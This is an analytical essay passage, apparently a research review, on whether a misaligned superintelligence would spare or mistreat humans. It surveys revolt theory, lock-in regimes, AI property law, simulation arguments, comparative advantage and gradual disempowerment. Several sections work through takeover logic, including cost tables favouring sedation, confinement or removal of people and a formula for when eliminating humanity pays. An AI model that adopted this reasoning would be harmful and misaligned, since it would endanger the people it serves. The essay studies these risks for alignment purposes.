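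This objection is strongest if developers either solve alignment for every AI or fail completely. But they might succeed with some AIs and fail with others. The AIs that cared about people could then enforce laws against those that didn't, and a misaligned system would have a self-interested reason to behave as long as the enforcers were strong enough to punish it.

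## Whether anyone could punish bad treatment

If no AIs cared about people, a misaligned system could face a threat of punishment only from the people it mistreated, from other AIs just as indifferent to people, or from powers it couldn't see, such as an alien civilisation or whoever might be running it in a simulation.

### Misery and revolt

Researchers who have studied when people rebel mostly find that misery alone is a poor predictor, although the argument from stability assumes that miserable people rebel.

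In *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962), James Davies compared Dorr's Rebellion in Rhode Island in 1842, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. Each followed a long period of improvement and then a short, sharp decline. Davies argued that people had come to expect further improvement, and rebelled when the gap between their expectations and their lives became intolerable. He thought people who had always been destitute were more likely to despair, because staying alive took all their energy. But he only compared cases in which a revolution happened, so we can't tell from them how often people put up with a sharp decline.

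Ted Gurr developed a similar idea in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He used the term "relative deprivation" for the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. On this view, a prisoner who expects a bed and gets a mat may be more dangerous than one who has always slept on the floor. A superintelligence could narrow the gap by improving people's lives or by lowering their expectations. It might even hold back improvements it could make, in case it later wanted to withdraw them.

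Gordon Tullock, in *The Paradox of Revolution* (1971), applied the free-rider problem to a single rebel. If a successful revolution would be worth 1,000 units to each person, and one more rebel raises its chance of success by one in a million, joining brings that person an expected benefit of 0.001 units. If joining also carries a 5% chance of a punishment as bad as losing 500 units, the expected loss is 25. Making people so miserable that they value a revolution twice as much raises the benefit to only 0.002. Tullock therefore expected private rewards, such as a post in the new government, and private punishments to determine who takes part, though he allowed that some people might join for the excitement.

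In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler tested whether grievance or opportunity better explains why civil wars start. They used data on 161 countries and 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999 to estimate the chance that a war would start within five years. Income inequality and a lack of political rights explained little of the risk, while conditions that made it easier to pay for a rebellion or recruit for it explained more. For a country with average characteristics, the risk was 11.5%. It fell to 8.6% if ten percentage points more boys attended secondary school, and to 10.4% if the economy grew one percentage point faster. The risk was 22% where exports of raw materials, which rebels can plunder, were worth about a third of national income, and 1% where there were no such exports.

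These estimates don't cleanly separate the two explanations, because a young man with no schooling or job has both less to lose by fighting and more to resent. *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* (James Fearon, 2005) found that the result for raw materials wasn't robust. *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (Lars-Erik Cederman, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug, 2013) found that inequality between ethnic groups makes war more likely, even if inequality between individuals doesn't. So grievance probably matters, but rebels also need money, weapons and some means of organising, and a superintelligence might control all of these.

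The best evidence for the argument from stability may be how badly rulers predict revolts. Timur Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) explains why revolts are hard to predict, using an example of ten people who hide their real opinions. Each will protest in public once a certain share of the population is already doing so. Their thresholds are 0%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. The first person protests alone, because nobody else will join at 10%. But if one of the people with a threshold of 20% becomes slightly bolder and joins at 10%, the share rises to 20%. That is enough for the next person to join, and the protest grows until it includes nine of the ten.

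A ruler who saw only public behaviour couldn't have told the two populations apart. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 5% of East Germans said they had expected the revolution and 76% said it had completely surprised them. A superintelligence that also saw only public behaviour might treat people well because it couldn't tell how close they were to revolt. But one that could infer private opinions from speech, purchases and movements might notice the one person whose threshold had dropped, and bribe or isolate that person.

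North Korea shows that a regime can survive mass starvation among its people even without such abilities. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimated that the famine of the 1990s killed between 600,000 and a million people, or 3% to 5% of the population. Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek later put the figure at 240,000 to 420,000. Army officers reportedly plotted against the regime, but no popular uprising followed. Kim Jong Il stayed in power until he died in 2011, and his son succeeded him. In *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010), Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind attribute the regime's survival to its control of information, its use of force, its suppression of independent groups and its favours to the elite and the army.

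Many hungry North Koreans responded by trading food in illegal markets or crossing into China, which probably did more for them than a revolt would have. The regime had to look after the soldiers and officials it relied on, but a superintelligence that used machines to guard and govern wouldn't need to keep even that group content.

### Cheaper ways to keep the peace

Even if misery led people to revolt, a superintelligence could prevent a revolt without treating them well. It could watch people constantly, sedate them, confine them, keep far fewer of them, or keep none.

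The table compares these policies using invented figures, all as shares of the system's yearly output. As before, a disruption does damage equal to 50 years' output, so a 0.1% chance of disruption each year means average damage of 5% a year.

| Policy | Spending to keep the peace | Yearly risk | Average damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 0% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Good conditions | 3% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
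| Surveillance | 1% | 0.02% | 1% | 2% |
| Confinement | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Sedation | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| Good conditions for 1% as many people | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| No people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Good conditions are better for the system than neglect, as the argument from stability claims, but every other alternative to neglect is better still. Different figures could change the order of the middle rows. As long as people pose any risk, though, the system can't do better by keeping them than by keeping none.

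How much people produce can change which treatment is best for the system. If contented people contributed 5% a year and unhappy people under surveillance contributed 3%, the system would choose good conditions, because they would leave it a net gain of 1.5%, compared with 1% under surveillance. Sedated people would contribute almost nothing, so a system that needed their work would have no reason to sedate them. The need for calm therefore gives a superintelligence a reason to treat people well only if it already has a reason to keep them.

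If the system kept people sedated and mildly euphoric, they would survive without suffering but have no lives of their own. That makes sedation a problem for anyone who hopes only that people will be free from misery.

The arithmetic of small risks also favours getting rid of their source, since even the 0.01% yearly risk from contented people makes a disruption within 10,000 years more likely than not. Suppose a single disruption would end the system's project for good. Let h be the yearly risk from keeping people and δ the system's discount factor. The system could instead try to remove people at once, with a chance q that the attempt fails and ends the project. If people contribute nothing, the attempt is worthwhile when

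**q < δh / (1 − δ + δh)**

The system does better to keep people if they raise its output by at least δh/(1 − δ), even if removing them would certainly work. With h at 0.01%, the two limits are as follows.

| Discount factor | Chance of failure the system would accept | Extra output that would make people worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9% | 10% |
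| 0.9999 | 50% | 100% |

A system patient enough to meet the condition in the last row would accept a 50% chance of ruin in trying to remove people, if success let it escape a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, unless people doubled its output. The patience that was supposed to make the system gentle would make it willing to take this gamble.

A superintelligence could wait until the gamble was safer and treat people well in the meantime. It might also disarm people and leave them alive, but they could not then punish it for anything it did to them.

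### Regimes that could last

Human tyrannies have always depended on people. Rulers die, successors quarrel, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these weaknesses. They think AI would make it technically possible to set up an institution that pursued almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

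A human ruler's heirs may want different things, but an AI system can store an exact specification of its goals in many places and repair any copy that changes. Suppose the system keeps three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of an error in a given line, and corrects that line by majority vote. The majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, or about 0.001% with five copies. The system could also store copies of whole AIs and use them to check whether its later versions still interpreted the goals the same way.

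The institution would also need to defend itself. AIs could do the work of its police, soldiers and officials, so it wouldn't depend on the loyalty of people who might change sides. If it were already the strongest power in the world, it could watch for rebellions and stop them early. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Finnveden, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to human plotters. In the past, anyone who seized a country needed many others to cooperate, and each of them could refuse, but AI could replace those helpers.

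A locked-in regime could be kind or cruel, because the same methods would preserve either set of goals. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such a regime is possible, not that it is likely. If they are right, a far-sighted system needn't expect people's misery to eventually end its rule.

Holden Karnofsky had relied on a similar idea in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, on his blog Cold Takes, he admitted that his case for the idea was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it. The 2022 paper partly fills that gap, but it is still a forecast about institutions that nobody has built. It also relies on one institution being dominant, since a regime with rivals of similar strength would have to worry about them however well it controlled its own subjects.

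### Law among AIs

Rival AIs might give people somewhere to flee, as in Thompson's model. The economist Robin Hanson thinks they could also protect people who stayed, because AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares living among vastly superior machines to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they need the locals to respect property more than to share their values. He argues that people could live comfortably on their savings if AIs applied the same law to people as to one another.

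AIs might decide to exempt people from this law. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people should start now to enforce retirement and inheritance contracts so consistently that these contracts become part of the foundations of the law. AIs would then hesitate to break old contracts with people, for fear of undermining other contracts too. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, another of his posts, points out that interest rates have long been high and that typical wages are far above subsistence. Modest savings today could therefore support many descendants, provided that their property remained secure.

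This argument would apply even to people who had nothing left to sell, unlike the argument from trade. It might even be stronger if people were relatively poor. Suppose people own 1% of all wealth, and a general collapse of property rights would cost the AIs 50% of all wealth. The AIs would gain by robbing people only if the chance of causing a collapse was below 2%. If people owned 20%, the AIs would gain at any chance below 40%. But if the AIs could reduce the chance to 0.1%, they would gain by robbing people who owned only 1%.

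Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives reasons to think the chance would be substantial. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of non-federal wealth, and easily win any war that followed. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. When the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921, the economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated. An AI that helped rob people would have to wonder whether it would be next. It would also find less to buy, because other AIs would stop working and investing if they expected to be robbed.

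Assadi accepts that none of this would restrain a single AI that could defeat everyone else, because nobody would be left to lose trust in it. He gives a 5% to 10% chance of a sudden burst of software self-improvement, which might produce such an AI. His argument is weaker if that burst is more likely than he thinks.

Even if there were many AIs, they might agree on a rule that protected only themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of their online supplement, that one AI wouldn't lose trust in another for robbing people, just as a person wouldn't lose trust in a farmer for taking eggs from his hen. They compare human ownership of the Earth to a city whose laws give the mice most of the property and all the big decisions. It is easy to predict that the mice wouldn't stay in charge, even though it is hard to say how the arrangement would end. *On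 Owning Galaxies* similarly says that AIs might recognise one another's property, as countries recognise international law, but points out that people wouldn't be parties to the agreement.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that AIs may not need precedents to decide whom to trust. They might inspect one another's minds, or jointly build another AI to represent them all. People couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture at the University of Oxford, similarly argues that law in general helps people partly because they can handle only so much information, are prone to bias, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. AIs without these limits would have less reason to value law.

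Assadi doubts that AIs would find coordination so easy. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and an AI that helped to build a jointly owned enforcer could hide a back door in it. He also points out that Amazon doesn't rob a person selling ice cream on a beach, although it is far better organised. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Amazon and the ice cream seller both answer to the same police and courts, which are run by people. Assadi observes that expropriation tends to happen where two groups share no legal system. His most plausible example of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where the settlers found no authorities to negotiate with. He therefore expects people to be safer if many different AIs gradually join human institutions than if people suddenly face a separate society of powerful AIs.

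AIs that watched others rob people might conclude that they could be robbed too, since some would be weaker than others and most could expect newer models to overtake them. They might instead conclude only that AIs rob people, and much depends on which lesson they drew. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview (Filan, 2026), covers AI retirement, among other topics. An AI that expected to live on its savings one day would have a reason to object if others robbed people for being obsolete. Yudkowsky and Soares's farmer doesn't face that problem, because he can't become a hen. An AI's position may be closer to that of the people being robbed, unless the other AIs can convincingly promise that being an AI will always be enough to protect it.

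AIs could also take everything from people without breaking any law. *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that an advanced AI could find a legally binding way to get people to sign away their property. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Chalmers imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. In this scenario, the AIs might pay for the air of everyone already alive but charge later generations the market price. The commenter added that hyperinflation could wipe out people's savings. Hanson's contracts would protect people only if the law also limited what a majority of AIs could vote for.

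*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers another way other agents might restrain a paperclip-maker. As the damage it does grows, other agents gain more by stopping it. The paper relies on a market mechanism called VCG, in which agents report how much each option is worth to them and the option with the highest total wins. If another million paperclips are worth 50 to the paperclip-maker and the harm to everyone else is 30, it makes them. Once the harm reaches 60, the mechanism picks stopping. But someone has to run the mechanism, and the paperclip-maker has to obey it. If only AIs took part, the suffocation of every person on Earth would count for nothing unless it left one of those AIs worse off.

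### Helpers that an AI can't control

An AI with no equals might still face a threat from AIs it built. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017, revised 2018) argues that this threat could keep an AI designed to make paperclips from ever seizing power. He starts with a "jungle" economy, adapted from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which the stronger of any two agents can take everything the weaker one has. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than every person and always has a use for more resources ends up with everything.

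An AI that someone has just switched on to make paperclips can't seize anything until it spends resources on becoming stronger. If it spends 4 units to become strong enough to rob the next strongest person, who owns 10, it gains 6 and can use some of that to prepare to rob the person after. As long as every step brings in more than it uses and the AI has enough resources for the next one, it will become the strongest agent.

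Gans then blocks this path by assuming that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful requires one that specialises in acquiring power. The paperclip-maker would face the same problem with this helper as people face with a superintelligence. The helper would have a different goal, want more resources than the paperclip-maker had, and be stronger, so it would take everything and nobody would make any paperclips. The paperclip-maker foresees this and never switches the helper on. It can safely employ an AI that only does research, because that AI can't seize anything and would have the same reason not to switch on one that could.

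The paperclip-maker might try to give its helper the goal of gathering resources and handing them over. Gans replies that such a helper could never be certain it had done enough, so it would keep accumulating power in case it needed more, using resources that would otherwise go to paperclips.

Gans's result holds only if the paperclip-maker has practically no hope of controlling its helper. Suppose it could make 100 paperclips by trading, none if it switched the helper on and lost control, and a million if it kept control. With even a 1% chance of keeping control, it could expect 10,000 paperclips from switching the helper on, so it would take the gamble. A superintelligence might well have a better chance than that. Gans also accepts that his result fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its original goal, and he says his paper can't settle whether that is possible. The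 argument also doesn't rule out people deliberately building a power-seeking AI, for example to win a war.

Gans concludes that if AIs did regulate themselves in this way, they would get all their resources through voluntary trade, so a paperclip-maker couldn't make people worse off. This doesn't follow if AIs can also buy the things people need. A paperclip-maker that outbid hospitals for steel would harm their patients without taking anything by force.

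### Powers that the system can't see

A superintelligence that had defeated everyone on Earth still couldn't be sure that nobody was watching. Developers might have staged its victory as a test, and even a small suspicion of this might influence its behaviour if failing meant deletion.

The whole world might also be a simulation. Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) argues that if advanced civilisations often simulate minds like ours, most such minds are simulated, so any of them could reasonably suspect that it is simulated too. He suggests that this might give everyone a selfish reason to behave ethically, because whoever runs the simulation could reward or punish them. Even an unsimulated civilisation would have this reason, since it couldn't be sure that it was unsimulated.

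Real aliens could have a similar effect. Hanson and colleagues have proposed that humanity may have appeared early in the history of the universe and that "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly through space, will eventually meet. An AI from Earth that expected such a meeting would want the other civilisations to trust it. If it had wiped out its creators, those civilisations might conclude that it was ruthless or short-sighted, and attack it or refuse to deal with it. If its creators were alive and well, it could point to them as evidence that it could live peacefully alongside weaker beings.

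Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of powerful beings, which he calls the cosmic host. He argues that people may have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects these norms, and that it may be unwise to insist that human norms prevail whatever the consequences. His advice is mainly for people, but the prudential reasons could also apply to a misaligned superintelligence if the cosmic host could punish it.

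The argument can work even if these powers are unlikely to exist. Suppose sparing people would take a millionth of the system's resources, and an offended cosmic host would destroy everything the system had. The system should then spare people if doing so has more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that loss. It would be hard for the system to know enough about the rest of the universe to put the chance lower than that.

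The main objection is that the system would have to guess what these unseen powers reward. Some might punish cruelty to weaker beings. Others might be running a competition to find the most efficient maximiser, and delete any AI that wasted resources on its creators. If the system puts the first possibility at one in 1,000 and the second at one in 2,000, sparing people lowers its risk of destruction by one in 2,000, which is easily worth a millionth of its resources. If its estimates are the other way round, it should get rid of people for the same reason. The decision depends on which probability is larger, and a superintelligence may have little evidence about either. It might still spare people for the time being so that it can decide later.

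*What can we say about the cosmic host?* argues that Bostrom's idea depends on assumptions that need better support about what would motivate an advanced AI, whether aliens would be rational and want to expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. The cosmic host's norms might also have nothing to do with people. If the host cared mainly about how AIs treated one another, it might take as little interest in how they treated people as most governments take in how neighbouring countries treat mice.

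The way the system makes decisions matters too. If it considers only what its actions cause, it will spare people only if it expects someone to find out and respond. Some decision theories also tell an agent to consider what its choice implies about other agents that reason as it does. A system that followed one of these might spare people because doing so would suggest that similar but stronger AIs elsewhere would spare weaker beings such as itself. But it might instead conclude that ruthless AIs are the ones that survive, and take its own ruthlessness as a sign that it will survive too.

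Even a system that wanted to impress distant observers might do little for people. Keeping a few thousand people alive would take hardly any resources, so a ruthless AI would do it as readily as a peaceful one, and observers would learn almost nothing from it. Letting people flourish would be more convincing because it would require a larger sacrifice. But observers many light years away would have to know that the system hadn't faked its records or drugged people into looking happy. If they couldn't tell, the system would have no reason to do more than make people look well treated.

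## Whether people would remain worth keeping

A superintelligence with nobody to fear might still look after people because it wanted their work. Thompson relies on this when he assumes that people would stay worth taxing, as do Salib and Goldstein when they hope that trade could keep the peace long after AIs had surpassed people. All three appeal to comparative advantage.

### Why the abler side still hires

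Salib and Goldstein explain the idea with the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills her clients $1,000 an hour. She knows tax law and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but she could bill clients $500 in that half hour, so she comes out $200 ahead by hiring Betty.

The same could be true of people and far more capable AIs. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as it can. It is better than people at maintaining its own servers, but any computing power it uses to steer repair robots can't be used to find primes. It might therefore offer people something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for looking after the servers. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for its computing power than maintenance.

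The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) makes a similar argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor $200. If the computing power for the AI's hour could do $2,000 worth of engineering instead, it makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor. Smith thinks this would hold however plentiful computing power became, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it.

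The human doctor's job depends on those other uses of computing power remaining valuable. If computing power became so plentiful that the amount needed for an appointment would earn only $700 elsewhere, a patient could pay $700 for the AI and come out $300 ahead. The human doctor couldn't match that even if she worked for free. She would still have a comparative advantage in something, but it might pay very little.

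### The upkeep problem

Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law ensures there will be as many jobs as people want, or that they will pay more than some minimum. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that people could keep their advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of their present wages.

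Suppose a person's work is worth 2 units of energy a day to a superintelligence, and she needs 3 units a day to live. The system gains by hiring her at any wage below 2. If it pays her 1.5, it gains 0.5 and she gains 1.5. Both sides benefit, as the theory predicts, but she still starves. If the system paid her the 3 units she needs, it would lose 1 unit a day.

She could survive if she also owned a solar farm that produced 1.5 units a day. But the system could then take the farm and gain 1.5 units a day, which is more than it gains by employing her. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues more generally that a superintelligence doesn't have to pay people if it can force them to work or take what they have. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it only compares trading with not trading.

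It also depends on both sides continuing to exist. Suppose the system could take all the energy the person lives on and either do without her work or have a machine do it.

| Value of her work | Energy she needs | Energy a machine needs to do the work | System's gain from getting rid of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | No machine can do it | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | No machine can do it | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
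| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row she is worth keeping. In the last two rows she works just as well, but a machine can do the same work with less energy than she needs. People could therefore stop being worth keeping without becoming any less productive.

The energy needed to keep people depends on their standard of living. A human body runs on about 100 watts. According to figures in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*, people now use an average of roughly 2,400 watts each, including industry and transport. A self-interested system might feed a worker but heat her home only if the cold made her work badly.

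A person needs only about 100 watts of food, but growing it takes a lot of land. Crops turn at most about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them into food, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. Solar panels on the land that feeds one person could therefore supply around 2,000 watts to machines. A superintelligence might find a more efficient way to make food, so that each person would need less land, but it would presumably make its machines more efficient too.

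*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what happens to people when AI can do their jobs, summarises three reasons Matthew Barnett gives for expecting wages to fall. AIs might add so many workers to the economy that an extra worker, human or machine, would produce little without more equipment. Owners of land and other things in fixed supply could take a growing share of output, much as they did before the industrial revolution, when most people lived close to subsistence. And AIs could work for wages too low to feed a person.

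### Whether chips or energy run short

Alice hires Betty because Alice is short of time. An AI can copy itself, so Salib and Goldstein expect it to be short of computer chips or energy instead. They argue that however capable the AI becomes, people can keep a comparative advantage if the AI always has a valuable use for more of some scarce resource that human workers don't use up.

Suppose an AI could repair a server using one hour of chip time and 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity. A person could do the same repair without using a chip, but keeping her alive while she worked would take 3 kilowatt-hours. If the AI valued an hour of chip time as much as 10 kilowatt-hours, doing the repair itself would use the equivalent of 11, so it would gain by hiring her. If chips became so plentiful that an hour was worth only 1 kilowatt-hour, doing the repair itself would use the equivalent of 2, which is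 less than the 3 needed to keep her alive, so it would no longer gain by hiring her.

Salib and Goldstein accept this. They write that an AI short of energy would repair its own servers and would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Smith thinks chips are likely to stay scarce. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have changed much less, so something other than energy must be making the factories expensive. This is reasonable evidence about the near future, but chips are hard to make partly because of the limits of human engineers, and a superintelligence would have every reason to overcome those limits. It would keep building chips as long as each new one was worth more than the materials and power it used. Eventually it would probably run short of energy,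 land or matter, which people also need.

When Smith republished his essay two years later, he added that the real economic danger was AI using up so much land and energy that too little was left for people. He gives examples of markets sending scarce resources to distant buyers. Agricultural businesses take most of the water from the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s. He now favours laws limiting how much land and energy data centres can use.

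*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* objects that Smith's argument depends on simplifying assumptions that break down in conditions very different from today's. Smith's answer to the energy problem seems to concede a good deal, since it relies on governments rather than comparative advantage to protect people. Governments could do so only while AIs or their owners had to obey them.

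### A little sunlight

Even if people and machines compete for energy on Earth, there is far more elsewhere. Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because it would have the whole solar system to use. Yudkowsky disputes this argument in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024).

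He imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the energy the system collects by that fraction. The same fraction of French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault can easily afford to give away $77, but he still needs a reason to do it.

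Yudkowsky argues that people could trade their work for sunlight only if they produced more with it, by the superintelligence's standards, than the superintelligence could. Of the roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts the Sun gives off, around 170,000 trillion reach Earth, or some 21 million watts for each of about 8 billion people. Each person would have to be worth more to the superintelligence than anything it could do with that much power.

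Others reply that Earth's share is so small that even a slight reason to spare it would be enough. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay on LessWrong, points out that the system would also have the rest of the reachable universe, which makes Earth's share smaller by a factor of roughly 10²⁰. Another observes that workers earn far more than $77 by trading with billionaires. A commenter on another copy of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* adds that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift.

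These replies show that a small reason would be enough for a superintelligence to keep people, but not that it would have one. A system that gained nothing from people would still do very slightly better by using all the light, and it wouldn't care who had it first. Some commenters think an AI might care about people a little, but that is a different argument from saying people would be useful to it.

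A system with a weak reason to keep people might also choose a way that uses fewer resources. Yudkowsky notes that 800 billion watts would keep every human body running. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, and about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The arrangement that uses the fewest resources could keep everyone alive in sealed shelters under artificial light, with no forests, oceans or open sky.

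Earth's share of the available resources is also tiny only once the system has spread into space. A newly built superintelligence would have little besides the land, power stations and materials on Earth, and people would be using most of them. A commenter on LessWrong adds that extra energy early on would let it send out more probes, which could reach distant stars before the expansion of the universe carried those stars out of range. Keeping people might therefore mean giving up the most at the start, when they would also be most useful. The most dangerous time could come later, when machines had replaced people on Earth but the system still needed Earth's resources to expand.

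### Horses after the tractor

Working horses are the standard example of what can happen to those whose comparative advantage no longer earns enough to cover their upkeep. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Emily Kilby, 2007) compiles the figures for horses and mules on US farms, and the US Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics* gives the number of tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
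|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25 million | 0.2 million |
| 1930 | 19 million | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 14 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Horses could pull as much in 1960 as in 1920. But they had to eat whether or not they were working. By the US Department of Agriculture's estimates, their feed took up about 90 million acres around 1920, roughly a quarter of all harvested cropland. A farmer with a tractor could grow food for sale on that land instead. In cities, as Smith points out, the scarce resources were land for stables and people's time to look after the animals. Owners bred fewer horses and sold many for slaughter, though they had nothing against them.

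The decline took 40 years, and some of it was gentle, since many farmers didn't replace horses that grew old. Horse numbers later recovered. Kilby reports an industry estimate of 9.2 million in 2005, most of them for recreation, showing and racing. People kept those horses because they enjoyed having them around, which wouldn't help people living under a system that took no pleasure in their company.

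Unlike people, horses couldn't own land, learn a new trade, vote or organise. People who lost their jobs to AI could live on savings and investments, or demand support from their governments. The comparison with horses is therefore a poor guide to the first years of automation, though it would become a better one if people could no longer defend their property or their votes.

### Rulers who don't need workers

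Some governments already get most of their money without relying on their citizens' work. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten their hold on power. The first reason is much weaker for a state that lives on oil. Poor results often follow, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect a similar "intelligence curse" when states and companies can get their income from AI and no longer gain by investing in people.

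The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. Each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

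Resource income evidently allows rulers to neglect people but doesn't force them to. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) argues that rulers share the wealth widely when they face a serious threat of mass rebellion. Oman's sultan, for example, took power during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. If this is right, a ruler who doesn't need people's work may still treat them well out of fear, but a superintelligence might neither need their work nor fear them.

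Norway is also rich in oil, and its national fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that already had fairly strong democracies did not. Strong institutions might likewise protect people from the intelligence curse if they are in place before people lose their economic importance.

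Drago and Laine expect the new curse to be worse than the old one. Oil states still need some people to pump the oil, run the ministries and serve in the army, and they have a reason to prepare for when the oil runs out. AI could do all of that work and wouldn't run out. Some jobs might survive because customers prefer humans, but Drago and Laine think this wouldn't give governments a financial reason to invest in people. Parents may always want human teachers, for example, but a government with no use for educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools.

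The evidence for the resource curse is less settled than this suggests. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on resources didn't generally make them less democratic. Bad government may instead cause dependence on oil, because few other industries can survive under it. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work, which shows that usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people. This spending still fits Drago and Laine's second reason, since pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners.

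A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong objected that the essays avoid mentioning extinction, even though states might fight one another with dangerous AIs and feel little need to spare the people caught in between. The reply was that the essays were mainly for a different audience and that their proposals make sense even for lesser catastrophes. The omission is serious in the case of a superintelligence, because it might not leave people on land it could use, whereas a government that neglects its citizens usually leaves them where they are.

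### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their importance without any AI planning to take it from them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI took over the work, people would lose most of their wages and then much of their influence as customers. Companies that relied on AI could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist.

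Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford basic necessities, because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

If people's share of total income falls far enough, they can become unable to afford somewhere to live even while their income grows. Suppose people start with 90% of all income and AI-run businesses with 10%. People's income grows by 2% a year and the businesses' income by 10%. After 50 years, people earn 2.7 times as much as before, but their share has fallen to 17%, and the whole economy is 14 times as large. If the price of land has risen in line with the economy, land that used to cost a fifth of people's income now costs slightly more than all of it.

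Some things might still be cheap, such as captivating virtual worlds and drugs that make people feel good. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such forecasts, points out that they assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. A war, a financial crash or a political revolt might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that people would find it harder to organise resistance as AI came to shape politics and culture, but they can't rule out a successful revolt early on, when people still do most of the work.

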